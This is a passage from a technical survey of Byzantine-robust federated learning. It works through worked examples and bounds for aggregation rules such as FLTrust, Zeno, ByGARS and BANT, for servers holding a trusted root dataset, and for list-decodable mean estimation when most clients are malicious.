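The signed-message algorithm detects a traitorous commander when two different orders carry the commander's signature. A federated client sends one update to one server, so there is no second message that could conflict with it.

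Signatures are still useful in federated learning. Without some form of authentication, an outsider could pose as an honest client or alter its update in transit, and either would in effect increase f. Signatures do less against a Sybil attack, which *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) describes as an adversary joining the system as many clients at once, because each false client can have a valid key unless someone controls who receives one.

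Even a much stronger certificate would leave the two worlds indistinguishable. If every client could prove that it had run the official training program without modification, the malicious clients in the example would still pass, because they do run it, on invented data. Cao and colleagues test an attack of this kind, label flipping, in which malicious clients keep their training examples unchanged but give them the wrong labels. Excluding such attacks would require certifying the data as well as the computation.

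### What an honest majority guarantees

When fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the server can limit the error but usually cannot eliminate it. The exchange argument applies again, in a weaker form, once honest clients can differ.

In the earlier case, six clients report 0 and four report 10, with f = 4. A rule with bounded error, as defined earlier, must keep its squared error within some multiple κ of the spread of the honest reports. The six clients reporting 0 may be the honest ones, and their spread is zero, so the rule must output exactly 0.

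Suppose instead that the four clients at 10 are honest but have unusual data, while four of the six at 0 are malicious. The honest reports are 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 and 10, which average 6.67. The rule receives the same reports as before, so it still outputs 0. Its squared error is 44.4 and the honest spread (the average squared distance from the honest mean) is 22.2, so κ is at least 2.

The general calculation is just as short. Put n − f reports at 0 and f at some distance D, and let p = f/(n − f) be the share of honest clients at D in the second case. The squared error is p²D² and the spread is p(1 − p)D², so

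$$\kappa \ge \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

This is the minimum ratio given with the definition of bounded error, and the calculation shows why the guarantee weakens well before f reaches n/2. As the malicious share approaches one half, the rule may have to disregard nearly all the honest clients.

Robustness also introduces error when nobody attacks. If all ten clients in the example are honest, the true average is 4, but the rule still answers 0. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, report more generally that even with no malicious clients, the worst-case squared error of such a rule is at least f/(n − f) times the spread of the reports. In the example, the squared error is 16 and the spread is 24, so their ratio equals f/(n − f).

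*A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) explains Gupta and Vaidya's condition for a server to find the honest clients' best model exactly. The condition, called 2f-redundancy, requires every group of at least n − 2f honest clients to have the same best model as all the honest clients together. The threshold is n − 2f because the server can look for n − f consistent reports, but f of those may be false. When f reaches n/2, n − 2f is zero, so the right model would have to be clear without any client's data.

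Real clients rarely satisfy this condition, since their data differ. Liu and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance ε, the furthest that the best model moves when the server leaves out up to f of n − f honest clients. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than ε, and they describe one that guarantees 2ε:

1. For each group of n − f clients, the server computes the best model for their reported cost functions.
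2. It measures how far that model could move if f more clients were left out.
3. It chooses the group whose model moves least.

In the earlier example with ten clients, nine honest ones report values between 0.8 and 1.2 that average 1.0, and the tenth reports −59. If the best model for a group is its average, the server compares ten groups of nine. Leaving out one of the honest nine moves their average by at most 0.025. Any group that contains the −59 has an average below −5, which moves by more than 6 when the −59 is left out. The server picks the honest group and answers 1.0, which is within the guaranteed error of 0.05. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure takes too much computation to be practical. With 100 clients and f = 33, there are about 3 × 10^26 groups to check.

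Practical rules need the same majority, and their guarantees weaken in the same way as it shrinks. Chen and colleagues use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs. If all but a share α of the inputs lie within a distance r of the true value, the geometric median lies within

$$\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}\, r$$

of it. The factor in front of r is 2.25 when α is 0.1, 6 when it is 0.4, and 51 when it is 0.49. Because Chen and colleagues first average the clients' gradients in batches, α must cover every batch with a malicious member, along with honest batches that happen to be unrepresentative. Bad luck among honest clients therefore uses up part of the margin. Their bound on the final error can be larger than the best possible error without attackers by a factor of about √f, though they suspect that a better algorithm or analysis could reduce it.

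The limit is even clearer in Yin and colleagues' trimmed mean, because trimming f values from each end leaves nothing to average when n = 2f.

### How heterogeneous data lower the limit

More training cannot remove the error that remains under an honest majority. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) divide a method's error into an optimisation error, which shrinks as clients compute more gradients, and a Byzantine error, which stays proportional to the difference between honest clients' gradients. The Byzantine error disappears if all honest clients have the same data distribution. Shi and colleagues prove lower bounds for both errors and construct methods that match them, up to logarithmic factors and, for strongly convex problems, factors that depend on the shape of the loss function.

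They assume a fixed ceiling on the difference between honest gradients. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, object that such a ceiling excludes even basic tasks like least-squares regression, where the differences can grow without limit as the model moves away from the optimum. They use a more flexible condition. Let ∇F be the average gradient of the honest clients and ∇F_i the gradient of honest client i. The condition is

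$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|\nabla F_i - \nabla F\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla F\|^2$$

G limits the disagreement where the average gradient is zero, as it is at the best model, and B limits how quickly it grows as the average gradient gets larger.

Under this condition, the breaking point falls below one half. Ruan and colleagues give the current form of the bound. For a rule with robustness ratio κ, training stalls at a squared gradient of order

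$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

provided that κB² is small enough. With the smallest possible κ, which is f/(n − 2f), this becomes

$$\frac{f\,G^2}{n-(2+B^2)f}$$

This matches the lower bound that Allouah and colleagues proved for every learning algorithm in this setting. The denominator reaches zero when the malicious share is 1/(2 + B²). With 100 clients, the error in units of G², leaving out constant factors, is:

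| Malicious clients | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 3.0 | unbounded |
| 40 | 2.0 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 49 | 24.5 | unbounded | unbounded |

When B² = 1, the error is finite only if n > 3f, the same inequality as in the generals' bound. The match is a coincidence, since the server is honest and there is no equivocation. The limit on the fraction of malicious clients also changes with B², falling to one quarter when B² = 2 and rising to one half when B² = 0. A robust rule that fails when about a third of clients are malicious is therefore not failing because of the generals' bound.

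Ruan and colleagues also prove that their formula is tight when κ is larger than its minimum. They construct a rule that satisfies the definition of robustness but errs as badly as the definition allows in every round, so nobody can prove a better guarantee from κ alone. A particular rule, such as the median, may do better on a particular problem.

Random noise also adds to the error, because clients usually compute each gradient from a small sample of their data. Clients can remove the noise's contribution to the final error by sending a running average of their recent gradients, a technique called momentum, but the part that depends on G remains. Ruan and colleagues trained a digit classifier on very uneven data with 17 clients, four of them malicious. Momentum improved all four aggregation rules they tested, but none matched an average over the honest clients only.

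Four out of 17 is about 24%, far below the theoretical limit. Ergisi and colleagues, who also assume f < n/2, test malicious shares of 10%, 20% and 30%. Experiments at these levels provide little evidence about shares of 45%, where the guarantees are already weak.

### What each proof exchanges

The proofs of the 3f + 1 bound and the one-half limit both rely on a symmetry. In each, someone receives the same messages in two situations that differ only in who is honest but call for different actions.

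In the generals' proof, a lieutenant does not know who is lying about what the commander said. A signature can resolve this, as can knowing that the commander is loyal.

The server has no such uncertainty, because it has the messages from all ten clients and, with signatures, can prove what each one sent. But it cannot determine whose data are real. If the honest and malicious groups swapped roles, the right answer would change from 0 to 10 while every message stayed the same. The server's honesty does not help distinguish the two cases, because the server is honest in both and has seen neither group's data.

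To tell honest reports from false ones, the server needs a fact about the data. An honest majority provides one if honest clients have similar data, because the larger group of matching reports must then come from honest clients. In the theorems on robust aggregation, the server has no other such fact. Ergisi and colleagues state that it can use only n and f. Ruan and colleagues call this the "blind" server setting and exclude from it methods that score updates against clean data held by the server.

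## The view that a root of trust removes the limit on malicious clients

A root dataset gives the server the kind of information it lacked when five clients reported values near 0 and five reported values near 10. Suppose the server has 100 clean examples of its own that average 0.3. If honest clients have data like the server's, they are almost certainly the ones reporting values near 0, and the server can ignore the rest. This holds even if nine of the ten clients report values near 10, because the server compares each client's value with its own average, regardless of how many clients agree.

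Cao and colleagues argue that attackers keep getting past Krum, the median and the trimmed mean because, from the server's perspective, "every client could be malicious", so the server has no trusted reference for judging any of them. They propose that the server provide this reference itself.

This diagnosis is correct when at least half of the clients are malicious. It explains less about failures when fewer than half are malicious, because the honest majority already gives the server some basis for judging their updates.

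### The FLTrust rule

Each round of aggregation in FLTrust has five steps:

1. The server trains on the root dataset, starting from the current global model, and obtains a server update $g_0$.
2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_i$ between each client's update and its own. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.
3. It replaces negative cosines with zero. The result is the client's trust score, $TS_i = \max(c_i, 0)$.
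4. It stretches or shrinks each client's update to the length of the server update.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

As a formula, with $\|g\|$ for the length of g and $\langle g_i, g_0\rangle$ for the inner product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates), the global update is

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n} TS_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i, \qquad TS_i = \max\!\left(\frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|},\,0\right)$$

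Take a model with two parameters, a server update of (1, 0), one honest client and two malicious ones:

| Client | Update sent | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Malicious | (−8, −6) | −0.8 | 0 | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| Malicious | (6, 8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The weighted sum is 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.00, 0.96). Dividing by the total score of 1.4 gives about (0.71, 0.69). A plain average of the three updates is about (−0.40, 0.87), which would move the model backwards along the server's direction.

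An update is a vector, so an attacker can corrupt only its direction and its length. The trust score addresses direction, and rescaling addresses length. Without rescaling, the aggregate in the example would be about (3.03, 3.77), which is nearly five times as long as the server update and would come almost entirely from the attacker.

Clipping matters because the scores also appear in the denominator. Suppose both malicious clients send (−8, −6), and the server keeps their scores of −0.8. Multiplying a reversed update by its negative score corrects its direction, but the scores now add up to −0.8, and dividing by that sum reverses the direction again, giving an aggregate of (−2.4, −1.8). Honest clients with unusual data can also have negative cosines. In Cao and colleagues' tests on unevenly distributed handwritten digits, omitting the clipping raised the error rate from 0.05 to 0.28 with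 no attack.

The server also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues reason that short updates are more likely to be honest, so lengthening them reduces the influence of malicious ones. This step made little difference in their tests.

FLTrust leaves the server update out of the average. The server could include it with a trust score of 1, but Cao and colleagues advise against this because the root dataset is small and may not match the clients' data, so the server update would reduce the influence of honest clients. When they included it, an attack designed against FLTrust raised the error rate to 0.94, compared with 0.06 when they left it out.

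### Why the number of attackers seems not to matter

It follows from the formula that the global update always has a positive component along the server's direction, provided at least one score is positive. As a fraction of the server update's length, that component is

$$\frac{\langle g, g_0\rangle}{\|g_0\|^2} = \frac{\sum_i TS_i^2}{\sum_i TS_i}$$

In the example it is 1.00/1.4, or 0.71. The global update is also never longer than the server update. Both facts hold for any number of malicious clients, and they are the main argument for FLTrust.

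If nine malicious clients send (6, 8) alongside the one honest client, they hold 87% of the total weight, and the aggregate is about (0.63, 0.77). A thousand such clients would bring it close to (0.6, 0.8) but no further. The attacker is limited by how far its updates can deviate from the server's direction and still receive a positive score.

That limit is loose, however. If all ten clients are malicious and send (0.1, 0.995), each has a score of 0.1, but the weights depend only on the ratios between scores. The server therefore averages ten identical updates and moves the model 0.1 forwards and 0.995 sideways. FLTrust prevents backward movement, as the root dataset defines it, but allows large sideways movement.

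Regatti, Chen and Gupta, whose method is described below, also give a geometric argument for scoring by direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so an attacker who sends noise gets a score close to zero. But an attacker who knows the scoring rule can choose a direction deliberately.

Xinyang Cao and Lifeng Lai proposed a method of this kind in 2019, before FLTrust. Their server compares each gradient with a noisy one that it computes on its own small dataset, and filters out those that fail the comparison. Among later methods, *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) takes its reference direction from a root dataset, as FLTrust does.

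### Trying each update out on the server's data

Instead of comparing directions, the server can apply each update to a copy of the model and see whether the copy does better on the root dataset. Let $L_0(w)$ be the average loss of model w on that dataset, where loss measures how wrong its predictions are. For step size γ, client i's update reduces the loss by

$$d_i = L_0(w) - L_0(w + \gamma g_i)$$

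In the papers that follow, clients send gradients, which point toward higher loss, and the server subtracts them. The formulas here instead use FLTrust's convention, in which $g_i$ points toward lower loss.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score each update by

$$d_i - \rho\,\|g_i\|^2$$

with a small constant ρ. The second term penalises length, on the reasoning that a short update does less harm if it is faulty and that honest updates can more easily cancel it. The server ranks the clients by score, drops the lowest b and averages the rest. It draws the examples for scoring only after the updates have arrived, so an attacker may know the loss in general but cannot tailor an update to the particular examples. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues used just four examples at a time.

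Suppose 12 of 20 clients are malicious and b is 12. The server then keeps eight updates, which is also the number of honest clients. The top survivor must score at least as well as the best honest update, the next at least as well as the second-best, and so on down to the eighth. A malicious update can therefore survive only if it scores at least as well as an honest update that it displaces. Xie and colleagues call the surviving malicious updates harmless for this reason, but they are harmless only to the loss on the server's examples, which a backdoor need not affect.

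The argument requires b to be at least f. If b were 8, the server would keep 12 updates, and at least four of them would be malicious, however badly they scored. Setting b too high is safer than setting it too low, but it discards honest updates. So the server needs an upper bound on the number of malicious clients, which FLTrust does not require.

### Reputations that can be negative

*ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) needs no bound on the number of malicious clients because it discards no clients. The server gives each client a reputation score, starting at zero, and uses the scores to weight the clients' updates. In each round it tests the weighted combination on its own data, adjusts the scores to lower the loss, and repeats this a few times before changing the actual model. ByGARS++, a version that needs less computation, skips these tests and scores each client by a running average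 of the inner product between the client's gradient and the server's, which makes it closer to FLTrust than to Zeno.

ByGARS allows negative scores, which is an advantage here. In the earlier example, (−8, −6) is −10 times the honest update, so a negative weight recovers the honest direction. FLTrust cannot safely use negative scores because, unlike ByGARS, it divides by their sum. In one experiment, Regatti and colleagues trained a good model even when all eight clients reversed their gradients.

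If an attacker reverses every gradient, though, the server can recover the honest gradient by reversing it again. The convergence proof for ByGARS++ covers malicious clients that multiply an honest gradient by a random factor drawn from a fixed distribution, and it requires at least one client's factor to have a non-zero average. A Byzantine client could instead behave well until it had a high reputation and then attack, which the proof does not cover.

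### BANT

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, combine trial on the server's data with weights that carry over from round to round. They call the method BANT, for "Byzantines ANTidote". In round t, client i's weight is

$$\omega_i^t = (1-\beta)\,\omega_i^{t-1} + \beta\,\frac{\max(d_i^t,\,0)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max(d_j^t,\,0)}$$

The fraction is the client's share of all the loss reductions in that round. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights respond to new evidence. All clients start at 1/n. The server then updates the model using only the clients whose updates reduced the loss this time:

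$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \gamma \sum_{i\,:\,d_i^t > 0} \omega_i^t\, g_i^t$$

The memory is meant to protect honest clients, because an unlucky batch of training data can produce an honest update that raises the loss. A client that sends such an update contributes nothing in that round but keeps part of its weight for the next. Molodtsov and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client keeps part of its weight too, which is why they added the condition $d_i^t > 0$. If no update reduces the loss, the server leaves the model unchanged and moves all the weights towards 1/n.

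If the root loss is convex, every change that BANT makes to the model lowers that loss. Each accepted update lowers the loss by itself, and under convexity the loss of an averaged model is no higher than the average of the individual models' losses. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so two updates that each lower the loss can raise it when combined. Molodtsov and colleagues therefore offer a second method, AutoBANT, in which the server searches for the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that give the combined update the lowest root loss. In a third method, SimBANT, the server compares each client model's predictions on the root data with those of its own model.

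*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler scheme. The server computes the root loss of every client's model, splits the losses into a low group and a high group with a standard clustering algorithm, and averages the models in the low group. This also removes the need to know f, although the algorithm looks for two groups even when every client is honest.

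### Direction or loss

The three updates from the FLTrust example show where the two kinds of score differ. Let the current model be (0, 0) and the root loss be half the squared distance from (1, 0), so the server update is again (1, 0).

| Update | FLTrust trust score | Loss reduction, γ = 1 | Loss reduction, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Malicious (−8, −6) | 0 | −58 | −1.3 |
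| Malicious (6, 8) | 0.6 | −44 | 0.1 |

With a full step, the malicious update (6, 8) overshoots the minimum so far that a loss-based rule rejects it, while FLTrust shortens it and keeps it. With a step of 0.1, it reduces the loss more than the honest update does and would receive 57% of the weight in the first round of BANT with β = 1. Zeno's length penalty reverses this ranking. With ρ = 0.0005, which Xie and colleagues used with a step size of 0.1, the malicious update's score falls from 0.1 to 0.05, while the honest update's score falls only from 0.075 to 0.0745.

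For small steps, the loss reduction is roughly γ times the inner product of the client's update and the server's downhill gradient, $g_0$. If L is the greatest curvature of the root loss, then

$$d_i \;\ge\; \gamma\,\langle g_i, g_0\rangle - \frac{L\gamma^2}{2}\,\|g_i\|^2$$

*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* turns this lower bound into a score for Grad-BANT, which needs only gradients, so it doesn't have to evaluate the loss for every client. In the version without compression, a positive score guarantees that the update alone would reduce the root loss. An update with cosine $c_i$ gets a positive score only if it is shorter than $2c_i\|g_0\|/(L\gamma)$. The update (6, 8) has length 10, and its limit is 1.2 when γ is 1 and 12 when γ is 0.1, which matches the table.

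The two approaches therefore differ mainly in whether an update's length affects its score. *Zeno++* (2019), a version of Zeno for clients that report at different times, falls between them. According to *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026), the Zeno++ server scales each client's gradient to the length of its own gradient before scoring it. If the score is the inner product minus ρ times the squared length, this scaling makes it $\|g_0\|^2(c_i - \rho)$, which depends on the client only through the cosine $c_i$.

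Mai and colleagues also compared the two kinds of score as filters applied before a geometric median. With 60% of clients malicious and very uneven handwriting data, accuracy was 77% with the loss-based filter and 38% with the angle-based one when the server also trained the model a little on its own data. Without that extra training, both failed. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the score, because the loss-based filter always removed half of the updates, while the angle-based one removed every update with a negative cosine, however many there were. In some settings the angle-based filter eventually rejected every client and learning stopped.

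Both approaches become less informative as training succeeds. Regatti and colleagues note that near the best model, the inner product of two gradients computed from small samples is close to random, so honest and malicious clients become hard to tell apart. They therefore shrink the step sizes over time, so that noisy evidence from late in training cannot undo a reputation established early on.

### More than half, all but one, or any number

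Claims about how many clients may be malicious are easy to confuse. With 100 clients, "more than half" could mean as few as 51, "all but one" means 99, and "an arbitrary number" should mean any number up to 100. The last phrase appears in the titles of *ByGARS* and *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023), but not every paper that uses it allows all clients to be malicious.

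| Source | Most malicious clients claimed, out of 100 | Condition attached |
|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | More than 50 "in some cases" | Experiments only |
| Xie and colleagues (Zeno) | 99 | The server must set b to at least f |
| Kritharakis and colleagues | 99 | Every client takes part in every round |
| Molodtsov and colleagues (BANT) | 99 | Honest clients have similar data |
| Regatti and colleagues (ByGARS++) | 100 | Malicious clients only rescale or reverse honest gradients |
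| Cao and colleagues (FLTrust) | 100 | Root and client data come from one distribution |

Mai and colleagues make the most modest claim, that their method can "practically achieve" an honest majority even when most clients are malicious. Suppose 12 of the 20 clients in a round are malicious and the filter removes the ten clients with the lowest scores. If the filter works perfectly, eight honest clients and two malicious ones remain, which gives the geometric median the honest majority it needs. With the root dataset, the one-half limit still applies, but to the ten clients that pass the filter instead of all 20.

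Zeno's abstract promises tolerance of "an arbitrary number of faulty workers", but the next sentence assumes one non-faulty worker, so the claim is really all but one. Kritharakis and colleagues express theirs as two honest participants, the server and one client. Their explanation of why one client is enough takes only a few steps. Suppose that the root loss $L_0$ is within δ of the true loss L for every model, and that the server simply adopts the client model with the lowest root loss, $w_{\text{new}}$. If $w_h$ is the model of any honest client, then

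$$L(w_{\text{new}}) \le L_0(w_{\text{new}}) + \delta \le L_0(w_h) + \delta \le L(w_h) + 2\delta$$

The middle step holds because the server chose the model with the lowest root loss. The inequality doesn't depend on n or f, and the server can choose a malicious model only if it is nearly as good as the honest one. But the inequality guarantees only the progress of a single honest client, however many honest clients there are. It also applies to choosing one model, whereas the algorithm averages the low-loss group.

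BANT requires "only one reliably honest worker instead of a majority". Molodtsov and colleagues count the server as device number 1 in their problem setup, so on one reading the server could be that worker. The number of malicious clients still affects convergence speed, because the main term of their convergence bound contains the factor n/(n − f), which is 2.5 when 60 of 100 clients are malicious and 100 when 99 are.

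Cao and colleagues state their theorem for "an arbitrary number of malicious clients" and do not require even one honest client. In experiments, they report that FLTrust tolerated up to 90% malicious clients on handwritten digits, and 40% to 60%, depending on the dataset, under attacks designed for FLTrust. The server never counts clients or compares them with each other, so no step of the rule relies on an honest majority, although Molodtsov and colleagues write that FLTrust does. However, every malicious client with a positive score reduces the honest clients' share of the weight, so a growing malicious majority can degrade the model well before any formal limit.

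When all 100 clients are malicious, the server's root dataset is the only honest data in the system. A rule that "tolerates" 100 Byzantine clients can at most keep them from moving the model too far from what the server could learn from that dataset alone.

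## The view that trusted data buy a limited and measurable amount

On this view, clients' updates can be useful even when most clients are malicious. If 20 of 100 clients are honest, a server may do much better by using the updates along with its root dataset than by training on the root dataset alone. Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, provides ways to calculate the gain, which depends on the share of honest clients as well as the size of the root dataset and the number of parameters.

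The honest share is α = (n − f)/n, so α = 0.2 when 80 of 100 clients are malicious. Most of the theory concerns estimating a mean. Honest updates are random points scattered around the true mean μ, and the attacker can place the remaining points anywhere.

### A short list instead of one answer

In the example with five clients near 0 and five near 10, the server could at least have narrowed the answer to two candidates. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies two kinds of learning that build on this idea.

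In list-decodable learning, an algorithm sees only the untrusted data and outputs a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. In semi-verified learning, it also receives a small verified sample from the same distribution as the honest data and must give a single answer. A root dataset counts as a verified sample if it resembles the honest clients' data.

For mean estimation, suppose that the honest points have a variance of at most σ² along every direction, and that n is at least d/α, where d is the number of parameters. Charikar and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can, with high probability, output a list of O(1/α) candidates, at least one of which satisfies

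$$\|\hat\mu_j - \mu\| \le C\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

The constant C does not depend on n or d. If α is at least 0.51, one candidate is enough.

The length of the list depends on how many credible groups the attacker can form. If 80 of 100 clients are malicious, the attacker can split them into four groups of 20 whose updates cluster as tightly as those of the honest clients. There are then five equally credible answers, so a list must contain at least five to guarantee that it includes the right one. The attacker cannot add many more, because a credible group needs about 20 members. It could instead try to shift the honest group's average, but updates far enough away to shift it much would form a separate cluster.

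For Gaussian data, a more detailed version of the theorem allows a longer list with a smaller error. When α = 0.2, the list can have five candidates with an error of about 10.7σ, or ten with an error of about 4.8σ, leaving out the constant C.

### Why choosing takes so few verified points

For the list of ten, a model with a million parameters, and C = 1, one candidate is within 4.8σ of μ. The average of $n_0$ verified points typically misses μ by σ√(d/n_0), because small errors in a million coordinates add up. That is 1,000σ for one point and 100σ for 100 points. Matching 4.8σ with verified data alone would take about 43,000 points.

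Choosing from the list is much easier. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard test for two candidates. The server projects the verified points onto the line through both candidates and checks which side of the midpoint the points' average falls on, so noise in the other 999,999 directions has no effect.

Consider a rival candidate 19.2σ from the good one, or four times 4.8σ. The midpoint between them is 9.6σ from the good candidate, and μ is at most 4.8σ closer to the midpoint, so μ is at least 4.8σ from the midpoint on the good candidate's side. For Gaussian data, a single verified point falls on the wrong side less than once in a million times. With nine such rivals, the good candidate loses any test less than once in 100,000 times. The server can accept any candidate that beats every rival at least 19.2σ away. The accepted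 candidate may be up to 19.2σ from the good one, so its total error can reach 24σ, far below the 1,000σ error from using that one verified point alone.

In general, choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m verified points. Charikar and colleagues also give a converse. If k verified points are enough to learn, a server with no verified points could draw random groups of k untrusted points and learn from each group as if it were verified. About one group in (1/α)^k contains only honest points, so learning from roughly that many groups produces a list of answers that includes a good one.

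Requiring n to be at least d/α severely restricts federated learning. With α = 0.2, a model with a million parameters needs five million clients, and 100 clients are enough for a model with only 20 parameters.

### How small the honest share can be

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, studied a simpler problem in which they could find the exact point at which untrusted data become useless. There are many yes-or-no items, and each reviewer rates r of them, chosen at random. A share α of the reviewers are good, and each of their answers is wrong with probability p. The learner also gets the true values of a few random items. With enough reviewers, it can recover nearly all the values if

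$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

If each good reviewer rates ten items without error, the share of good reviewers need only exceed 1/1024. With an error rate of 10%, it must exceed about 1/357.

Without errors, the argument relies on counting. Ten items have 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns of answers. If more than 1/1024 of the reviewers of those items give the true pattern, fewer than 1/1024 must give some other pattern. The learner rules out every pattern given by 1/1024 of the reviewers or fewer. Repeating this for every set of ten items leaves only a limited number of substantially different solutions, and the learner uses the verified items to choose one. If exactly 1/1024 give the true pattern, the malicious reviewers can make all 1,024 patterns equally common, so the dataset contains no information.

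This tolerance requires the number of reviewers to grow as the number of items to the power r, which for 1,000 items and r = 10 is 10^30. Meister and Valiant's fast algorithm needs a number of verified items that does not depend on the total but grows as 2^(2r), which is over a million when r = 10. A slower method needs far fewer. The threshold itself does not carry over to federated learning, because a client reports on every parameter at once, but it may still be true there that each honest contributor has to contribute more when honest contributors are rarer.

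Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, show how a learner can use trusted answers selectively. They consider crowd workers who label examples, perhaps 80% of whom are malicious. Malicious workers alone can give an answer at most about 80% support, so the learner can accept any answer with more support than that. When support is lower, it can request the trusted answer and drop the workers who got it wrong. A constant number of trusted answers is enough if good workers' error rate is below α/16, where α is the fraction of workers who are good, or 1.25% in this case. The method relies on asking many workers the same question, which a federated server cannot do when each client trains on its own private data.

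### Why the gain needs many dimensions

With a single parameter, one verified point typically misses the mean by about σ, so a list with an error of 4.8σ is no help. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, made this precise for data in which each point has its own known probability of being corrupt. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1, the best achievable squared error is, up to a constant factor,

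$$\min_{t}\left(\frac{1}{N(t)} + t^2\right)$$

where N(t) is the number of points whose probability of corruption is at most t. Suppose there are 100 verified points and a million others, each corrupt with probability 0.8. Using only the verified points (t = 0) gives 0.01, while using everything (t = 0.8) gives about 0.64. The server should throw the million points away.

Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the same formula, multiplied by r², holds for points confined to a ball of radius r in any number of dimensions. This is consistent with the gain in high dimension, because the worst case in such a ball has all its variance along one line, which makes the problem one-dimensional. The gain therefore depends on how widely the honest variance is spread over different directions, rather than on the number of parameters as such.

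This gives a rough test of whether the clients can help. The squared error of the verified average is the total variance divided by $n_0$. The squared error of the best candidate is about the largest variance in any one direction, divided by α. Untrusted points therefore help only if the total variance is more than $n_0/\alpha$ times the largest variance in any one direction. With 100 verified points and α = 0.2, it must be more than 500 times as large, ignoring constants and logarithms.

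Charikar and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Suppose the server knows only that the answer lies in a d-dimensional ball of radius r. It can use the untrusted data to narrow this down to an ellipse that contains a good answer. The sum of the squared half-lengths of the ellipse's axes is on the order of r²/α, compared with dr² for the ball, so the ellipse can be as wide as the ball in only about 1/α directions. The attacker can create serious doubt only in those directions, and the server needs the verified data only to resolve that doubt.

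### Using the root dataset only where clients disagree

Zhao and Wan apply this idea to federated learning in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*. They dispense with the list. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the average of the clients' gradients and how much they vary along each direction.
2. It finds the p directions with the largest variance. If the variance reaches a threshold λ in all p of them, it removes some clients at random, with higher probabilities for those further from the average in these directions. It then returns to step 1.
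3. Once fewer than p directions reach the threshold, it stops removing clients. It uses the root dataset's gradient in the top p directions and the remaining clients' average in all the others.

As a formula, with P for the projection onto the top p directions, $g_0$ for the root gradient and $\bar g$ for the remaining clients' average, the estimate is

$$\hat g = P g_0 + (I - P)\,\bar g$$

The variance threshold protects the directions that the server leaves to the clients. Suppose honest clients make up a share α of the remaining clients, and their average lies a distance D from the overall average along some direction. They alone add at least αD² to the variance in that direction, so if the variance is below λ, D is below √(λ/α). Malicious clients can shift the average further only by raising the variance to at least λ, and the server ignores the clients in directions where the variance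 is that large.

The removal step must not eliminate the honest clients. Zhao and Wan show that, with high probability, the fraction of the honest clients they track that is removed in each pass is at most half the fraction of all remaining clients removed.

Their proof requires p to exceed 8/α, so 41 directions are enough when α = 0.2. In a model with a million parameters, the root dataset then determines 41 numbers, which can be estimated fairly well from a hundred examples, and the clients determine the other 999,959.

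If each client averages its gradient over m examples, the expected squared error of the estimate is at most about

$$\frac{3\sigma^2 p}{n_0} + \frac{15\lambda}{2\alpha}, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{32\sigma^2}{m}\left(1 + \frac{2d}{\alpha n}\right)$$

When the number of clients is much larger than d/α, the bound essentially stops depending on the number of parameters, d. With α = 0.2 and 100 examples both at the server and at each client, it is about 13σ². The root dataset alone gives σ²d/100, so the clients provably help once the model has more than about 1,300 parameters. The constants in such proofs are usually pessimistic, so the clients may also help with smaller models.

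The bound assumes that malicious clients are chosen at random, or that the attacker adds them to an honest population. If the attacker can inspect every honest gradient and choose which to replace, the clients' part of the error grows from the order of 1/√α to the order of 1/α. When α = 0.2, these factors are about 2.2 and 5. Zhao and Wan expect most real attacks to fall between these two cases.

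### From one gradient to a trained model

For strongly convex problems with enough clients, the same paper bounds the distance between the final model and the best one. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the distance is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

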